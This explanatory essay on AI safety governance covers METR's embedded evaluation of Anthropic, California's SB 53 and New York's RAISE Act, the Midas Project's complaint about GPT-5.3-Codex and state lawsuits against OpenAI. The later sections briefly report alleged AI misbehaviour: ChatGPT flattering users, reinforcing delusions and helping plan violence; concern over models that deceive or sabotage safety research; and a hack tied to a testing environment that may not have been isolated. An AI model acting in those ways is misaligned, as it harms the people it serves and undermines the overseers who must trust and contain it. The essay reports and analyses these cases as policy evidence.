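In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive it. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help criminals and some, such as training details, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

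METR's six-member team received Anthropic hardware and desks and could use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's conclusions.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anonymous sources told Reuters that the companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have employees watch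 the evaluators at work.

METR has since published work done under both the old and new terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the old terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

| | Review published on 20 October | Assessment published on 5 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | The internal report and extensive other confidential data |
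| What Anthropic could remove | Any part, or the whole review | Any information that was not already public |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing from the earlier review, which it could have blocked entirely, but removed a great deal from the later one, over which it had less power. This is probably because the earlier reviewers had seen only a document that Anthropic wrote, while the later team saw much more that a competitor would want. According to METR, Anthropic said it removed confidential details because competitors could use them to move faster. This is plausible because a study of how a company speeds up its research is bound to contain such information. But one of Reuters' sources pointed out that the information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what people need to judge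 a model's risk.

METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions but not all the evidence for them, so Anthropic kept Amodei's word about "key findings" only if the phrase means conclusions alone. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether the findings depended on what was missing. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The assessment passes the onion test because readers know roughly what kind of thing they aren't seeing. But they can't tell whether a missing passage was commercially sensitive or merely embarrassing, so they have to trust METR, which saw it.

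### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) makes the fullest case against METR, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not one. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

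METR refuses cash from AI companies but says they have given it access and tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. Gyges thinks the access and tokens are worth millions of dollars. He also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at RAND, a research institute, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who once ran Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects everyone expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits he can't prove it.

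METR does not seem to have replied to Gyges. Four months before his article, METR staff wrote in their *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given them more confidential information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. That is relevant to whether companies control what METR publishes, but not to its friendships or funding. METR has also said in the past that it did not claim to be auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight. That is a good answer to the charge that METR pretends to be a regulator, but it also means that Amodei, in making the comparison with bank supervisors, promised more than METR did.

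Some of these objections are weaker than others. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably buy the tokens it now gets free. A small staff can also do useful spot checks. If a tenth of a company's test records are false and an inspector picks 20 at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one is false. The check works only if the inspector, rather than the company, chooses the records and can recognise a false one.

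Friendship and the threat of losing access are more serious, because they could affect which questions an evaluator asks, and a question she decided not to ask would leave no record. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, adds the prospect of a job. One evaluator on the Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about working there. METR disclosed the talks, but could still answer "No" on the AI Evaluator Forum's standard checklist, which covers only whether evaluators work for the company at the time of the assessment. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. I think METR should have taken this person off the assessment.

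METR's published findings are the best evidence in its favour. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about AI that automates research, and later published an updated review covering changes that Anthropic planned to make. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator who only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have published neither criticism. But Anthropic could tolerate both, and METR has not yet had to say that a valuable model was too dangerous to release.

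Replacing METR would not remove the difficulty. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture's staff may have fewer friends in AI safety, but they have a fee to lose, as Arthur Andersen's auditors did. METR also has to be credible to people who distrust the whole field. Curi (2026) notes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, and Olson reports that sceptics think Anthropic's competitors would find METR's ties to it unacceptable. An evaluator chosen by a government or several rival companies would answer this complaint better than one chosen by Anthropic.

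### How a penalty changes a statement

METR's staff can tell the public that Anthropic has crossed a threshold, but they can't make the company respond, whereas a government can. The possibility of a penalty also makes a company's statements more informative before anyone is punished.

Suppose a company announces that it has tested its new model for dangerous abilities. Honest managers would have run the tests and said so. Dishonest managers would have skipped them, but would still make the announcement 90% of the time if there were no penalty for lying. An observer who initially thought the managers were equally likely to be honest or dishonest should be only 53% confident that they are honest after hearing the announcement. If fear of a penalty reduced the 90% to 30%, she should be 77% confident.

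California's SB 53 has applied legal penalties for false statements since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. A company may still withdraw a promise, but if it makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

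The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models, how the company manages that risk, and whether it is following its framework. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation was.

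The law gives special protection to staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or federal authorities that it has broken this law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also may not use a contract, such as a non-disparagement agreement, to stop them from reporting. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. These provisions don't cover leaks to journalists. They also don't cover most engineers and recruiters, though other employment laws may protect those workers.

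New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025, after agreeing changes that brought the two closer, but it does not take effect until January 2027.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
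| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

The penalties are small. California's largest fine for one violation is $1 million, about 20 minutes of OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If managers thought there was a 5% chance of paying that fine, the expected cost of lying would be $50,000, far less than the cost of delaying a major model by a day. The fine alone is unlikely to reduce lying from 90% to 30%. An investigation may frighten managers more, because the attorney general can demand internal records and question staff under oath.

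Companies that sell shares to the public face a stronger deterrent. Under American securities law, investors can sue if the documents for a share sale are materially misleading, and their losses could run to billions of dollars. But this law protects investors, so it gives managers most reason to be careful in what they say about dangers that would hurt the share price.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

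The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Fortune (2026) reported the allegation and quoted the group's founder, who called the alleged failure "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

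OpenAI told Fortune that the group had misread the framework. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to act on its own over long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model.

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sets out the Midas Project's side. She notes that OpenAI wrote in the safety report's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI also says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, the ability its defence depends on. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, concluded that the framework was unambiguous.

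The good-faith exception might protect what OpenAI said about its safeguards, especially since OpenAI disclosed the problem in the same report. But the exception covers only statements, and failing to follow the framework is a separate violation. If the Midas Project's reading is right, an honest misunderstanding would not clear OpenAI of that violation, though it might reduce the penalty. SB 53 does not specify who benefits when a framework is ambiguous. Courts often read an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, and a similar rule here would give companies a reason to write clearly.

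The California attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. As of early December 2026, the state does not appear to have announced a penalty against any company under SB 53. The lack of announced penalties is weak evidence that companies are complying, since investigations are often confidential and take more than a year.

### Eight states against OpenAI

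State officials have moved faster under older laws against deceiving consumers. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, their main argument is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general said OpenAI claimed ChatGPT was safe while this was happening.

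OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into the product, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It added that "no system can be perfect" and that it would work with states on industry-wide rules. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stricter safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims.

The deception case will depend on what OpenAI told people. American courts often treat vague praise of a product as salesmanship, so a general claim that ChatGPT is safe may be harder to punish than a specific claim about how it responds to a suicidal teenager. Florida, which in June became the first state to sue the company, makes a more serious allegation. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses OpenAI and Altman of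 concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. If that is true, there should be emails to prove it, and a lawsuit can force OpenAI to produce them. Outsiders could then compare what the company's leaders said with what they knew, which is seldom possible.

Breaking these laws can also cost much more. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. That is 18,000 times the largest penalty for one violation of SB 53. AI companies therefore have far more reason to be truthful with their customers than to be truthful about the risk of catastrophe, although that risk may matter more.

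The gap may narrow. In August a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack, accusing the company of failing to confirm that its isolated testing environment really was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). By October the lawsuits also covered hacking, as Fortune reported in *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

### Whether penalties make companies promise less

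A company that can be fined for breaking its safety framework can reduce that risk by promising less in it. Suppose a company would take nine of ten precautions whatever the law required. Promising all ten would put it in violation, so its lawyers might cut the list to five easy ones. The company would then avoid a violation, but the public could no longer hold it to the other five.

Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence that this happens. The company supported SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, instead of submitting the RSP. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. The more detailed promises stayed in the RSP, which the law does not require Anthropic to follow. Anthropic presented the RSP as a voluntary policy that could go beyond legal requirements.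 This approach has some merit, because Anthropic's lawyers might have removed the ambitious goals from both documents if every one carried a fine.

Two months later, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from the RSP anyway. The dates don't support blaming SB 53 for the change. Karnofsky began arguing for it in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the law, and the RSP was outside the law's scope by the time Anthropic rewrote it.

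Frameworks were also vague before anyone could be fined for breaking them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The paper found the commitments too vague to show whether a company had kept them. It was published in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so repeating the scoring could show whether the documents became vaguer afterwards. For now, the evidence that penalties lead companies to promise less is mostly one company's decision to write two documents.

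SB 53 may also give the RSP more legal force than it appears to have. Anthropic can ignore a safeguard in the RSP without breaking the law, but falsely announcing that the safeguard was in place would arguably break it. The law forbids misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk, regardless of which document promised the safeguard.

Gallagher proposes that someone other than the companies set minimum standards. Accounting works this way in the United States, where a nonprofit board supervised by a federal regulator writes the rules that auditors apply. She also quotes an opposing view from Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, who thinks the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know what the best standards are. His objection is strong against detailed rules about which tests a model must pass. It is weaker against a rule that every framework must name an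 observable trigger, the action that will follow and who will check it, since none of these depends on the latest model. A company could still promise little under such a rule, but readers could tell that it had.
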